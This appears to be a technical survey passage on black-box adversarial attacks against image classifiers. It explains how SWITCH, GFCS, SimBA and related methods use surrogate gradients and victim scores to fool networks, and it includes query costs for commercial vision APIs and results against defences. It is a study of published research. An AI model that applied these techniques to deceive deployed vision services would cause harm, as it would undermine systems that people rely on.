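# Simple black-box attacks that search over surrogate gradients and ensemble weights

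## Score-based attacks, surrogate models and the estimators that combine them

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier labels it wrongly while a person still sees the same picture. How hard it is to make one depends on the attacker's access to the classifier. A "white-box" attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute which way to push every pixel. A "black-box" attacker can only send in images and read the outputs, so they have to find that direction another way, and each attempt uses a query.

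An attacker can compute gradients on surrogate models, which are other classifiers for the same task, and test the resulting directions on the victim model, the classifier under attack. SWITCH, from Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020) in *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, and GFCS, from Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods is Easy*, do this simply. They use a surrogate's gradient as the candidate step and the victim's scores to check whether it helped. BASES, from Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, perturbs the image against a weighted group of surrogates and adjusts the weights. All three groups claim to match or outperform more elaborate methods with fewer queries. Judging that claim requires knowing what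 the elaborate methods do and why researchers thought them necessary.

### The problem and its terms

The victim model is a function f that takes an image x, made of D numbers between 0 and 1 (height times width times three colour channels), and returns one score per class. A query is one image sent to the model, together with the scores it returns. An untargeted attack succeeds if the top-scoring class is anything other than the original class y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it is a class t that the attacker chose in advance. ImageNet, the standard test set in this field, has 1,000 classes, so an untargeted attack has 999 acceptable answers and a targeted attack has one.

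The attacker needs a number that shows progress before the label flips. The usual choice is the margin loss, the gap between two class scores:

untargeted: L(x) = (highest score among classes other than y) − f_y(x)

targeted: L(x) = f_t(x) − (highest score among classes other than t)

With this sign, which Lord and colleagues use, the attacker increases L and succeeds when it is positive. Cai and colleagues use the opposite sign in BASES, so the attacker decreases the loss and succeeds when it is negative.

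The norm bound limits how far the image may move. The l2 norm bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and a common setting is √(0.001·D). For a 224 × 224 colour image that is about 12.3, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.03 per number, or 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. Under the l-infinity norm, no single number may move by more than a fixed amount, 0.05 for instance. When a step carries the image outside the bound, the attacker projects it back to the nearest allowed point, either by shrinking the whole perturbation to the permitted length (l2) or by clipping the change to each number separately (l-infinity).

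The query budget in ImageNet experiments is commonly 10,000 per image, and an attack that hasn't succeeded by then counts as a failure. Querying a real service takes time and costs money. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) gives the price of Google's Cloud Vision service as $1.50 per 1,000 images and estimates that some rival attacks would cost $150 per image.

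### What a gradient costs

A white-box attacker climbs the loss directly: compute the gradient, take a step along it, project, repeat. An attacker with scores but no gradients can try to reconstruct the gradient numerically. The textbook method is finite differences. Nudge one number in the image up by a small σ, then down by σ, and compare the losses:

∂L/∂x_i ≈ [L(x + σe_i) − L(x − σe_i)] / 2σ

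Here e_i is an array with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Estimating one component of the gradient takes two queries. A 224 × 224 × 3 image has 150,528 components, so a full gradient takes 301,056 queries and is enough for only one step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did the same calculation in *ZOO*, an early score-based attack, for Inception-v3, a classifier with larger inputs, and got 536,406 queries. A budget of 10,000 queries would cover about 3% of the components of the smaller image, with no queries left for updating it. Chen and colleagues therefore updated a few coordinates at a time, without estimating the whole gradient first, and sampled the important pixels first.

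A cheaper approach is to probe along random directions. The random gradient-free estimator (RGF) draws q random vectors u, measures the slope of the loss along each, and averages:

estimate = average over the q vectors of [L(x + σu) − L(x)] / σ · u

The number of queries falls from hundreds of thousands to about q, but the estimate is very poor. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) derives a formula for its error. For uniformly random unit vectors, the formula implies that the estimate recovers a share q/(D + q − 1) of the gradient's squared length. With q = 50 and a 224-pixel image, the share is 0.03%, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the true gradient. Attacks built on such estimates still succeed because undefended classifiers are fragile enough that a barely correct direction is sufficient,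 but each step takes about 50 queries.

### SimBA: skip the estimate

If a barely correct direction will do, there may be no point in estimating anything. This is the idea behind SimBA, the "Simple Black-box Attack" of Guo and colleagues. The attacker fixes a set of orthonormal directions (unit vectors at right angles to one another) and a step length ε, and then repeats a short loop:

1. Pick a direction at random from those not yet used.
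2. Add ε times that direction to the image and query the victim model. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change.
3. If it does not fall, subtract instead of adding, and query again. If that works, keep it.
4. If neither sign works, discard the direction and pick another.

A targeted attack keeps a step if it raises the probability of the target class. Guo and colleagues measured an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, because the second query is needed only when the first fails. Since the search directions are orthogonal, no step can undo an earlier one, and the perturbation's length after T steps is at most √T·ε. The attacker therefore knows in advance how fast the perturbation can approach the norm bound. At their setting of ε = 0.2, an l2 bound of 12.3 allows about 3,800 accepted steps.

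That leaves only the step length and the set of directions to choose. The simplest set changes one colour of one pixel at a time. Guo and colleagues also tried low-frequency waves from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. On a ResNet-50 victim, 98% of the wave directions lowered the correct class's probability when either added or subtracted, against 73% of the pixel directions. The waves were accordingly faster, with a median of 582 queries per untargeted attack against 944, but they got stuck more often. In targeted attacks, the wave version had still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version eventually succeeded on every image. Restricting the search to promising directions thus makes an attack faster but more likely to get stuck, and this trade-off is sharper when the directions come from surrogate models.

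SimBA fits in 20 lines of code and has lasted well. *BlackboxBench* (2023) lists it first among random-search attacks, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still describes it as a strong baseline. Its weakness is that its search directions carry no information about the network or the image. Ma and colleagues point out that a high share of its steps are rejected as a result, and each rejected step uses queries without changing the image.

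### Why transfer alone looked unreliable

Surrogate models supply informed search directions. Two networks that learn the same task from similar data tend to respond to similar features, so a perturbation computed on one often fools the other. This is called transfer, and the earliest black-box attacks relied on it entirely. The attacker computed an adversarial image on a surrogate and sent it to the victim model, with no guarantee that it would work.

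Transfer often worked for untargeted attacks. Cai and colleagues cite a well-known transfer method, MIM, that fooled some victim models 87.9% of the time in untargeted attacks but succeeded about 20% of the time at best in targeted ones. The gap makes sense because almost any strong disturbance of a network's features will change the label, while producing a particular wrong label requires much closer agreement between the two networks. Ma and colleagues add that transfer does badly when the architectures of surrogate and victim differ widely. Cheng and colleagues point out that a pure transfer attack has no means of correction, which I think is the limitation the field found most frustrating.

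 When the surrogate's gradient leads into a region where the victim model still answers correctly, the attacker goes on following it.

Scores supply the missing correction, so it was natural to combine the two approaches. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, report that several teams in the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge used transferred images as starting points for a query-based search. From 2019 on, researchers built the surrogate into the search itself. Lord and colleagues think this was the right idea, but that the methods that followed were more complicated than necessary and were built on the assumption that transfer fails more often than it does.

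### The prior-guided estimators

Some of these methods use a surrogate to help estimate the victim's gradient, some train a model to propose queries, and one simply mixes a transfer attack with SimBA. A method is more "elaborate" here if the attacker has to train, estimate or tune more.

**P-RGF** (2019) keeps the random estimator and tilts it. Let v be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1. Cheng and colleagues build each test direction as

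u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r

where r is a random unit vector at right angles to v, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the tilt. They derive the best λ in closed form, but it depends on the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's, which the attacker does not know. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparative evaluation of black-box attacks, accordingly lists the estimation of that similarity as the method's first step. It takes a query along v, plus ten queries along random directions every ten iterations to gauge the gradient's length. If the similarity is high enough, the formula sets λ to 1 and the attacker steps along v without further probing. The bar is remarkably low: with q = 50 and a 224-pixel image, a cosine of about 0.026 clears it. P-RGF needs no training, but the attacker must still choose q, the probe size σ and the step size.

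**ODS-RGF** (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) replaces random test directions with surrogate gradients of randomly weighted class scores. *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, which introduced the method, reports that random pixel noise barely changes a network's scores, so most random probes return little information. With a VGG-19 surrogate and a ResNet-50 victim, the surrogate directions spread the victim's outputs about ten times as far apart as Gaussian noise did. The effect disappeared when the surrogates were random networks, so the directions depend on what the surrogate has learned. The attacker trains nothing and has no similarity to estimate, but must still assemble a gradient estimate at every step and set the step size and the number of samples (ten in the paper's ImageNet runs). The paper also uses the same directions in SimBA's accept-or-reject loop, and GFCS falls back on this variant,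 called SimBA-ODS.

*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduces **SimBA++** and **LeBA**, which also start from SimBA. Both choose pixels with probability proportional to the size of the surrogate's gradient there, and blur each change over the neighbouring pixels. SimBA++ alternates this search with an ordinary transfer attack, which gives the search a better starting point and helps it when it gets stuck. The attacker has to set how long each phase lasts. LeBA also retrains the surrogate during the attack. Each query shows how much the victim's log-probability changed along a known perturbation, and the attacker adjusts the surrogate until its gradient predicts that change and its probability matches the victim's. Fitting a gradient this way requires differentiating through it. LeBA also needs a buffer of past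 queries, a factor that reconciles the scales of the two models' gradients, and a weight between the two training losses. With the same surrogate and the training switched off, LeBA is identical to SimBA++.

**TREMBA** (2019) trains a generator before querying the victim model. Huang and Zhang's generator has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which turns the code into a perturbation that fools the surrogates. To attack a victim model, they keep the decoder fixed and search over codes, estimating the gradient from random samples as before but in far fewer dimensions. The decoder's output satisfies the l-infinity bound by construction, so the search needs no projection. The drawback is the training, which used 49,000 images for ImageNet and must be repeated for each target class in a targeted attack. Being able to target any of the 1,000 classes would require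 1,000 generators. The attacker must also set the search's sample size, sampling spread and learning rate.

The **Simulator Attack** trains a stand-in for victim models in general. In *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Ma, Chen and Yong (2020) first ran Bandits, a score-based attack, against many networks and recorded the queries and outputs. They then trained the Simulator with meta-learning, which teaches a model to adapt quickly from a few examples. The Simulator is fine-tuned on the opening queries of a recorded attack, then predicts the network's outputs for the rest. In a live attack, the first few iterations query the victim model. After that, only every m-th iteration does, with a round of fine-tuning each time, and the Simulator handles the others without querying the victim. The attacker must choose the warm-up length and m, as well as all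 the settings for Bandits. Cai and colleagues object that such simulators take a lot of computation to train and are hard to scale to large datasets. Ma and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, all of which have small images.

### What the attacker is assumed to have

The simple and elaborate attacks share a threat model, or set of assumptions about the attacker's access. The attacker receives the class scores for every query and has at least one surrogate model trained on the same task as the victim model.

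The first assumption had some basis when these attacks appeared. Guo and colleagues noted in 2019 that commercial services such as Google Cloud Vision and Clarifai returned continuous confidence scores. A service that returns only its top label would block score-based attacks in this form, though other attacks can work with only the label.

The second assumption is harder to assess, because the standard experiments almost guarantee that it holds. Lord and colleagues took all their ImageNet networks, both victims and surrogates, from the same public library of pretrained models, so the two share a task, a list of classes and usually a training set. Tashiro and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker typically can't get the victim's training data, so they also tested surrogates trained on different data. They trained five surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes that did not overlap with the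 classes under attack, and used them to guide an attack that sees only the victim's top label. After 10,000 queries, the median untargeted perturbation had an l2 length of 0.98, compared with 0.57 with ordinary surrogates and 4.30 with none, so the mismatched surrogates kept most of the benefit. But this attack was not score-based, and the mismatched images were still ImageNet photographs, so the result is only weak evidence about victims whose training data look nothing like the attacker's.

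Lord and colleagues call the realism of the threat model controversial and say they are "agnostic" about it. Their interest is analytical. They argue that researchers who study attackers with this much access should know how easy the problem becomes, and that an attack that uses only surrogate gradients is evidence that the networks have learned much the same function.

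## Trying surrogate gradients one at a time

P-RGF uses queries to estimate how closely the surrogate's gradient matches the victim's. A more direct check is to take a step along the surrogate's gradient and see whether the victim's loss goes up. If the loss goes down, the natural next guess is a step in the opposite direction. SWITCH repeats this check with a single surrogate model. The first stage of GFCS repeats it with a pool of surrogates and is stricter about which steps it keeps.

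### SWITCH

Ma and colleagues start from the clean image and record the victim's loss there as L_last. Untargeted attacks use the margin loss, and targeted attacks use the logarithm of the target class's probability. In both cases the attacker wants the number to rise. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the current image and normalise it. Under the l2 bound this means dividing by its length; under the l-infinity bound it means keeping only the sign of each component. Call the result v.
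2. Take a step of size η along v, project back inside the norm bound and query the victim model. If the loss is at least L_last, keep the new image.
3. Otherwise, query a step of size η along −v. If that loss is at least L_last, keep that image.
4. If both losses are below L_last, move to whichever of the two images has the higher loss.

Each iteration uses one or two queries. Under rule 4, the attacker knowingly makes the image worse to get a new gradient. SWITCH has one surrogate and no randomness, so an attacker who stayed put would compute the same gradient at the same image and keep failing. The risk is that L_last is now lower, so the next step may go straight back to the previous image. In SWITCH-RGF, a variant from the same paper, the attacker builds a random gradient estimate instead of applying rule 4.

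### Why the opposite sign usually works

The sign flip rests on a first-order Taylor expansion. For a small enough step,

L(x + ηv) ≈ L(x) + η · v·∇L(x)

where ∇L is the victim's gradient, which the attacker can't see. If the loss fell after the step along v, then v·∇L(x) must be negative. Reversing the step reverses the sign of that term:

L(x − ηv) ≈ L(x) − η · v·∇L(x) > L(x)

A surrogate gradient that points the wrong way is still useful, because the attacker learns from one bad query to step in the opposite direction. If the victim's loss were exactly linear around the image, one of the two signs would always work unless v were exactly perpendicular to the victim's gradient.

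Real networks curve. Ma and colleagues name two circumstances in which both signs can fail: the step is too long for the linear approximation, or the slope along v is close to zero. Adding the next term of the expansion shows how they combine. Write a for the slope v·∇L(x) and c for the curvature of the loss along v. Then

L(x ± ηv) ≈ L(x) ± ηa + ½η²c

Both signs lower the loss when c is negative and |a| is smaller than ½η|c|. The image is then so close to the top of a ridge that even the uphill step of size η goes past the top and ends lower. A short enough step with the right sign would raise the loss along any direction with a nonzero slope, but SWITCH and GFCS both keep the step size fixed.

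Ma and colleagues counted how often this happens on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. In untargeted l2 attacks on four victim models, the attacker had to try the opposite sign in 56% to 62% of iterations, and the opposite sign raised the loss in 60% to 69% of those cases, so both signs failed in roughly 18% to 25% of all iterations. In targeted attacks, both signs failed in 34% to 39% of iterations.

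These numbers seem poor for the surrogate, since even a random direction points the wrong way only half the time, but its first few steps on an ordinary image are probably much better. The numbers pool iterations over all images, and an image that the attack never solves contributes thousands of iterations. Against PyramidNet-272, one of the four victims, SWITCH failed on 10% of images, and by the paper's query counts those images used about 69% of all queries.

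### How well SWITCH did

Ma and colleagues tested SWITCH on 1,000 images from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) and TinyImageNet. They attacked four victim models for each CIFAR dataset and three for TinyImageNet. The surrogate was a ResNet-110 for CIFAR and a ResNet-101 for TinyImageNet. The l2 bound was 1.0 on CIFAR and 2.0 on TinyImageNet, the step size was a tenth of the bound, and the query budget was 10,000. They compared SWITCH with seven other attacks and with a baseline that follows the surrogate's gradient whether or not the loss rises.

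The table compares SWITCH with two of its seven rivals on one victim per dataset, under the l2 bound. P-RGF used the same surrogate as SWITCH. Square Attack uses random search and needs no surrogate. Each cell shows the success rate and the mean and median number of queries, with every failed image counted as 10,000 queries.

| Dataset, victim model and goal | No switching | SWITCH | P-RGF | Square Attack |
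|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-272, untargeted | 39.8% / 6,077 / 10,000 | 90.0% / 1,442 / 83 | 100% / 853 / 666 | 99.8% / 786 / 436 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-272, untargeted | 68.5% / 3,225 / 20 | 95.7% / 548 / 20 | 100% / 407 / 280 | 100% / 217 / 98 |
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet-121, untargeted | 25.6% / 7,542 / 10,000 | 98.6% / 311 / 56 | 99.5% / 1,262 / 794 | 98.5% / 707 / 196 |
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet-121, targeted | 4.3% / 9,608 / 10,000 | 74.7% / 3,457 / 983 | 84.0% / 4,714 / 3,782 | 70.1% / 4,809 / 3,568 |

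The cleanest comparison is with the no-switching baseline, which uses the same surrogate and step size. Checking the loss and allowing the opposite sign raised the success rate on TinyImageNet from 25.6% to 98.6%. So the surrogate's gradient held a lot of usable information, but an attacker who followed it without checking the loss got little of it.

How SWITCH compares with rival attacks depends on which average is used. Among the attacks that succeed reliably, it has by far the lowest median query count in every row. The paper's main tables average only over successful attacks, which gives SWITCH a mean of 490 queries against PyramidNet-272 on CIFAR-10, fewer than any of the six rivals that work under the l2 bound. When the supplementary tables include failures, its mean rises to 1,442, more than any of the six. SWITCH fools the model on most images within a few dozen queries but makes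 little progress on the rest. It is therefore preferable when an attacker is limited to a few hundred queries, but other attacks are better when the limit is 10,000 per CIFAR image.

The l-infinity results are weaker. In untargeted attacks on TinyImageNet, SWITCH succeeded on 85% to 93% of images, while Square Attack succeeded on more than 99% with similar median query counts (74 against DenseNet-121, compared with 73 for SWITCH). Ma and colleagues also attacked three TinyImageNet victim models protected by image-cleaning defences. SWITCH had the best success rate against ComDefend, at 92.5%, but reached only 80% against JPEG compression, where three attacks without a surrogate exceeded 96%.

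Of the seven competing attacks, only P-RGF used a surrogate. Beating Square Attack, which had none, shows that a surrogate helps, but only the comparison with P-RGF tests whether a simple use of a surrogate works better than an elaborate one.

### The gradient stage of GFCS

Lord and colleagues keep the plus-or-minus test but change what surrounds it. The attacker supplies an image, a victim model, a surrogate pool, a norm bound and a step length ε. A second list holds the surrogates still untried at the current image, and at the start it contains the whole pool. Until the victim model's label changes, the attacker repeats these steps:

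1. Draw a surrogate at random from the untried list and remove it from the list.
2. Compute the gradient of that surrogate's loss at the current image and divide it by its l2 length. Call the result v.
3. Add εv to the image, project the result back inside the norm bound and query the victim model.
4. If the victim's loss is strictly higher than before, keep the new image. If not, do the same with −εv.
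5. After a success with either sign, put the whole pool back on the untried list. After a failure with both, leave the image alone and draw the next surrogate.

If the list runs out, the attack has stalled. The attacker tries coimage directions until one raises the loss, then returns to the surrogate gradients.

GFCS differs most from SWITCH in step 5. A GFCS attacker never accepts a worse image, and doesn't need to, because another surrogate can supply a different direction at the same point. The attacker draws surrogates without replacement, trying each one once before giving up on the gradients. Trying a surrogate twice on the same image would be useless because its gradient would be the same. Once the image changes, all the gradients are new, so the attacker refills the pool, since a surrogate that just failed may now work.

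Normalising in step 2 keeps the direction of the surrogate's gradient and discards its length. The length depends on how steeply the surrogate's scores vary, so it is a poor guide to how far to move against a different network. The attacker sets that distance separately.

The projection in step 3 comes before the query, so every image that the victim model scores is within the norm bound. This matters for fair evaluation as well as correctness. SimBA's original design has no norm bound, and Lord and colleagues complain that some evaluations run it without one and then count the attack as a failure if the final perturbation is too long.

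### Which classes go into the margin

GFCS uses the victim's scores to choose the two classes in the untargeted margin loss, and uses the surrogate only to compute the gradient of the gap between their scores.

Suppose the victim model ranks "tabby cat" first and "lynx" second, while the surrogate's second choice is "tiger cat". The attacker differentiates the surrogate's lynx score minus its tabby score, even though the surrogate considers lynx unlikely, because lynx is the class closest to overtaking tabby cat on the victim. Choosing lynx needs no extra query, since the last one already returned the victim's ranking. In SWITCH, the surrogate's scores determine the runner-up, so the attacker in this example would push towards tiger cat and use the victim's scores only to accept or reject the step.

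For targeted attacks, Lord and colleagues replace the margin with the logarithm of the target class's probability, as Ma and colleagues do, so there is no runner-up class to choose.

### Step length and image size

The step length ε is the only setting an attacker has to tune in GFCS. Lord and colleagues chose it with a small grid search on images not used in the main experiments, with ResNet-152 as the single surrogate and VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 as victims. They chose 2.0 for all three victims as a compromise, rather than tuning ε to each network. Each victim had its own better value, and slightly different settings would have reduced the query count further but lowered the success rate by about one percentage point.

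A step of 2.0 is large for a 224-pixel image, where six steps in the same direction nearly reach the usual l2 bound of 12.3. The corresponding default is 0.2 in SimBA-ODS, whose implementation Lord and colleagues based their code on. Spread evenly over the image, though, a step of 2.0 changes each color value by only about 0.005, or a little over one level on the 0–255 scale.

The step size has a best value because of the curvature term in the formula above. While the loss is nearly linear, doubling the step doubles the gain from a single query. But the curvature term grows with the square of the step, and eventually a good direction fails in both signs only because the step overshoots the improvement.

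Mixing networks can also create a mismatch in image size. Inception-v3 takes images 299 pixels wide, while most of the surrogates take images 224 pixels wide. Many networks still run on images of the wrong size, because a pooling layer near the end reduces its input to a fixed size, but objects then appear at a scale the network was not trained on. Lord and colleagues found that this problem weakened some published attacks. They fixed it by adding a resizing operation (bilinear interpolation) as the first layer of each surrogate, so that the surrogate processes the image at its own resolution. Because the operation is differentiable, the gradient can be passed back through it to the victim's resolution. They gave the competing attacks the same correction.

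### What a step is worth

The Taylor expansion also gives the expected gain from a step. For a direction v of length 1,

gain ≈ ε · v·∇L(x) = ε · ‖∇L(x)‖ · cos θ

where ‖∇L(x)‖ is the length of the victim's gradient and θ is the angle between that gradient and v. The step length and the gradient length are the same for every candidate at a given image, so candidates differ only in their cosine. A cosine of −0.3 is as good as one of 0.3, except that it costs an extra query to find out.

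To judge a surrogate's cosine, one needs to know what a random direction would achieve. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, derive a formula for gradient estimates in attacks that see only the victim's top label. With a single random direction it reduces to the average absolute cosine in D dimensions:

average |cos θ| = Γ(D/2) / (√π · Γ((D+1)/2)) ≈ √(2/(πD))

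Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a 224-pixel colour image, D is 150,528 and the average is about 0.002. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 therefore gains roughly 50 times as much per step as a random direction. The advantage per query is larger, about 70 times, because a random direction has the wrong sign half the time and so needs 1.5 queries on average.

A cosine of 0.1 is realistic for CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues attacked a WRN-28 network with eight different surrogates and measured average cosines between 0.108 and 0.235 in untargeted attacks, and between 0.085 and 0.189 in targeted ones. When they replaced the surrogate's gradient with a random vector at every step, the cosine was 0.026. (The formula gives 0.014 for CIFAR's 3,072 dimensions, so they may have averaged differently.) Successful attacks took 751 queries on average with random vectors,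 147 with the ResNet-110 surrogate at a cosine of 0.108, and 63 with a large ResNeXt at 0.235. Compared with random vectors, ResNet-110 had a cosine about 4 times higher and needed about 5 times fewer queries, while the ResNeXt had a cosine about 9 times higher and needed about 12 times fewer. This is close to what the linear model predicts.

A higher cosine doesn't always mean fewer queries. A DenseNet-100 surrogate had a cosine of 0.221 but needed 116 queries, more than a VGG-19 with half the cosine. Averaging the cosine over a whole attack doesn't show when the good steps came, and it gives more weight to images with long attacks.

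The evidence for ImageNet is less encouraging. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) computed the cosines between the gradients of different ImageNet models, found them all close to 0 and described the directions as almost orthogonal. This doesn't rule out the approach, because in so many dimensions a cosine of just 0.02 would still be ten times the random value. The factor of 50 is therefore only an illustration of how little agreement an attacker needs, since no work cited here shows that ImageNet surrogates typically reach a cosine of 0.1.

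The agreement also changes during an attack. Cheng and colleagues found that the cosine between the gradients of a ResNet-152 surrogate and an Inception-v3 victim was highest at the start and fell over the iterations. A surrogate is thus most useful in the first few steps, which fits the SWITCH results, where the attack succeeds quickly on most images but takes much longer on a minority. There is also some evidence that the alignment itself is what matters. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) describes a way of training models so that their gradients are less aligned, and reports that perturbations transferred less well between them as the alignment fell, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

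### A seven-query attack

A toy case with three dimensions shows how the pieces of the GFCS gradient stage fit together. Let the victim's loss be exactly linear with gradient (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The loss starts at −2.0, the attack succeeds when it rises above 0, the step length is 1, and there is no norm bound. Three surrogates propose the same directions wherever the image is:

- A proposes (0, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.
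- B proposes (−1, 0, 0), with a cosine of −0.6.
- C proposes (0, 1, 0), with a cosine of 0.8.

Suppose the random draws come out as A, B, C and C again.

| Draw | What the attacker tries | Victim's loss | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | the clean image | −2.0 | 1 |
| A | plus, then minus | −2.0 both times; rejected | 2 |
| B | plus, then minus | −2.6, rejected; −1.4, kept | 2 |
| C | plus | −0.6, kept | 1 |
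| C | plus | 0.2, success | 1 |

The total is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 queries. The attacker can pick C twice in a row because C's success refilled the pool. B's gradient points the wrong way but still helps, with one extra query. A's direction has no effect on the victim's loss, and the attacker uses two queries to find that out. SWITCH also accepts steps that leave the loss unchanged, so an attacker with only surrogate A would keep moving along (0, 0, 1), using one query per step, without ever changing the loss.

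Drawing C three times in a row would finish the attack in four queries. Averaged over all possible orders, the attack takes about 8.6 queries, or 6.25 without A in the pool. A useless surrogate slows the attack a little but cannot send it in the wrong direction, because the attack uses the victim's scores to reject bad steps.

The pool doesn't guarantee progress. If B and C were missing, the attacker would spend two queries on A and stall, with the loss still at −2.0. Each stall uses two queries for every surrogate in the pool. A larger pool therefore uses more queries per stall, but it stalls less often because all its surrogates have to fail at the same image. These queries are a tiny share of a budget of 10,000. The more serious problem is that the attacker has no untried gradients left at that image. With a single surrogate and no fallback, this ended the attack on between 24% and 62%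 of ImageNet images, depending on the victim model.

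## Fallback directions when every surrogate gradient fails

After a stall, the fallback only has to find one step that raises the victim's loss, because the attack can then resume with a new gradient from every surrogate. The main concern is how many queries it takes to find that step.

An attacker can try fixed directions (SimBA), estimate a gradient from random noise (SWITCH-RGF), or use surrogate directions other than the loss gradient (GFCS). GFCS stands for "Gradient First, Coimage Second", where "Coimage Second" refers to the fallback. In this fallback, the attacker takes the same trial steps as in SimBA, but along combinations of a surrogate's class-score gradients instead of single pixels.

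The table compares the options for an Inception-v3 victim, whose 299 × 299 colour images contain 268,203 numbers.

| Fallback | Source of the directions | Dimensions searched | Queries per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | fixed in advance | 268,203 | 1 or 2 |
| Low-frequency waves | fixed in advance | a chosen fraction of 268,203 | 1 or 2 |
| Random gradient estimate | random noise | 268,203 | about 50 |
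| Coimage directions | a surrogate, at the current image | at most 1,000 per surrogate | 1 or 2 |

### Fixed pixels and waves

SimBA uses fixed directions for the whole attack, so its results are only indirect evidence of how well they would work after a stall. Pixel steps together span the whole image space, so unless the victim's gradient is zero, at least one pixel has a nonzero slope, and a short enough step along it in the right direction raises the loss. But the gain is tiny, because the absolute cosine between a pixel step and the victim's gradient, averaged over all pixels, cannot exceed 1/√D, which is about 0.0019 for Inception-v3. *DP-TRAE* (2025), which describes an image-privacy method built on SimBA-style steps, uses fewer queries by changing blocks of neighbouring pixels together.

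Low-frequency waves are another way to move many pixels at once. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) builds them from the function

φ(i, j) = cos((i + ½) · j · π / N)

where i is a pixel's position, j is the frequency and N is the image width. Multiplying one such function for the rows by another for the columns gives a two-dimensional wave, which varies slowly across the image when both frequencies are low. *QEBA* (2020), which presents an attack that sees only the victim's top label, gives the usual reason for preferring these waves: low frequencies hold most of an image's critical information, including information about the gradient, while high frequencies are mostly noise.

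An attacker who keeps only the low frequencies loses the guarantee, because the victim's gradient at that image may have little low-frequency content. Guo and colleagues therefore started with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and added another 1/32 whenever they ran out. The waves help less on small images. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, attacks using waves needed 353 queries on average, compared with 322 for attacks using single pixels.

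### A random gradient estimate

Ma and colleagues built SWITCH-RGF because plain SWITCH has no way to raise the loss when both signs of the surrogate gradient fail. SWITCH-RGF then makes a random gradient-free (RGF) estimate from 50 directions and steps along it. An iteration that uses this fallback takes 53 queries: two for the failed surrogate steps, 50 for the estimate and one for the loss at the new image. The attacker takes the estimated step without checking that it raises the loss, so the loss can still fall.

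The quality of the estimate depends on the size of the image. Cheng and colleagues' error formula implies that an estimate from 50 directions has these cosines with the true gradient:

- 0.13 on CIFAR-10 (3,072 dimensions)
- 0.06 on TinyImageNet (12,288 dimensions)
- 0.014 on Inception-v3 images (268,203 dimensions)

The CIFAR-10 figure is about as good as the 0.108 that the ResNet-110 surrogate averaged in untargeted attacks on a WRN-28 victim. The estimate is therefore a reasonable substitute for a surrogate gradient on CIFAR-10, although it uses 50 queries instead of one or two. With the same 50 queries, it is about nine times worse on ImageNet-sized images than on CIFAR-10.

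The results fit this pattern. Each cell shows the success rate and the mean and median number of queries under the l2 norm bound, with failed images counted as 10,000 queries.

| Dataset, victim model and goal | SWITCH | SWITCH-RGF |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-272, untargeted | 90.0% / 1,442 / 83 | 100% / 555 / 369 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-272, untargeted | 95.7% / 548 / 20 | 100% / 241 / 107 |
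| TinyImageNet, DenseNet-121, untargeted | 98.6% / 311 / 56 | 99.4% / 1,064 / 663 |
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet-121, targeted | 74.7% / 3,457 / 983 | 83.0% / 4,593 / 3,549 |

On both CIFAR datasets, the fallback solves every remaining image and more than halves the mean query count. The median rises because the attack now makes at least one 50-query estimate on many images that SWITCH would have solved in a few dozen queries. On TinyImageNet the mean rises too, and in the untargeted attack it more than triples while the success rate increases by 0.8 percentage points. Plain SWITCH gets past most of these stalls by moving to a slightly worse image, which takes only two queries. SWITCH-RGF replaces that move with a 50-query estimate.

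Against victim models with image-cleaning defences, the estimate lowered SWITCH's success rate from 92.5% to 74.7% for ComDefend, from 93.2% to 69.7% for Feature Distillation and from 80.0% to 43.6% for JPEG compression. An attack built entirely on random estimates succeeded on only 31.3%, 10.2% and 3.2% respectively, so the estimates carried little information about these models. Ma and colleagues suggest that the defences obscure the gradient. This seems likely, because the probes change the image only very slightly and compression can erase small changes.

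### The coimage and its size

A coimage direction avoids the cost of searching the whole image space. Close to an image x, a surrogate's class scores are approximately linear:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

Here δ is a small change to the image, and J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per class and one column per pixel value. Each row is the gradient of one class score. The coimage is the set of all linear combinations of these rows. The kernel is the set of changes at right angles to every row, and these changes leave all the scores unchanged in the linear approximation.

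Lord and colleagues use the rank-nullity theorem to show how small the coimage is:

dimension of the coimage (rank) + dimension of the kernel (nullity) = D

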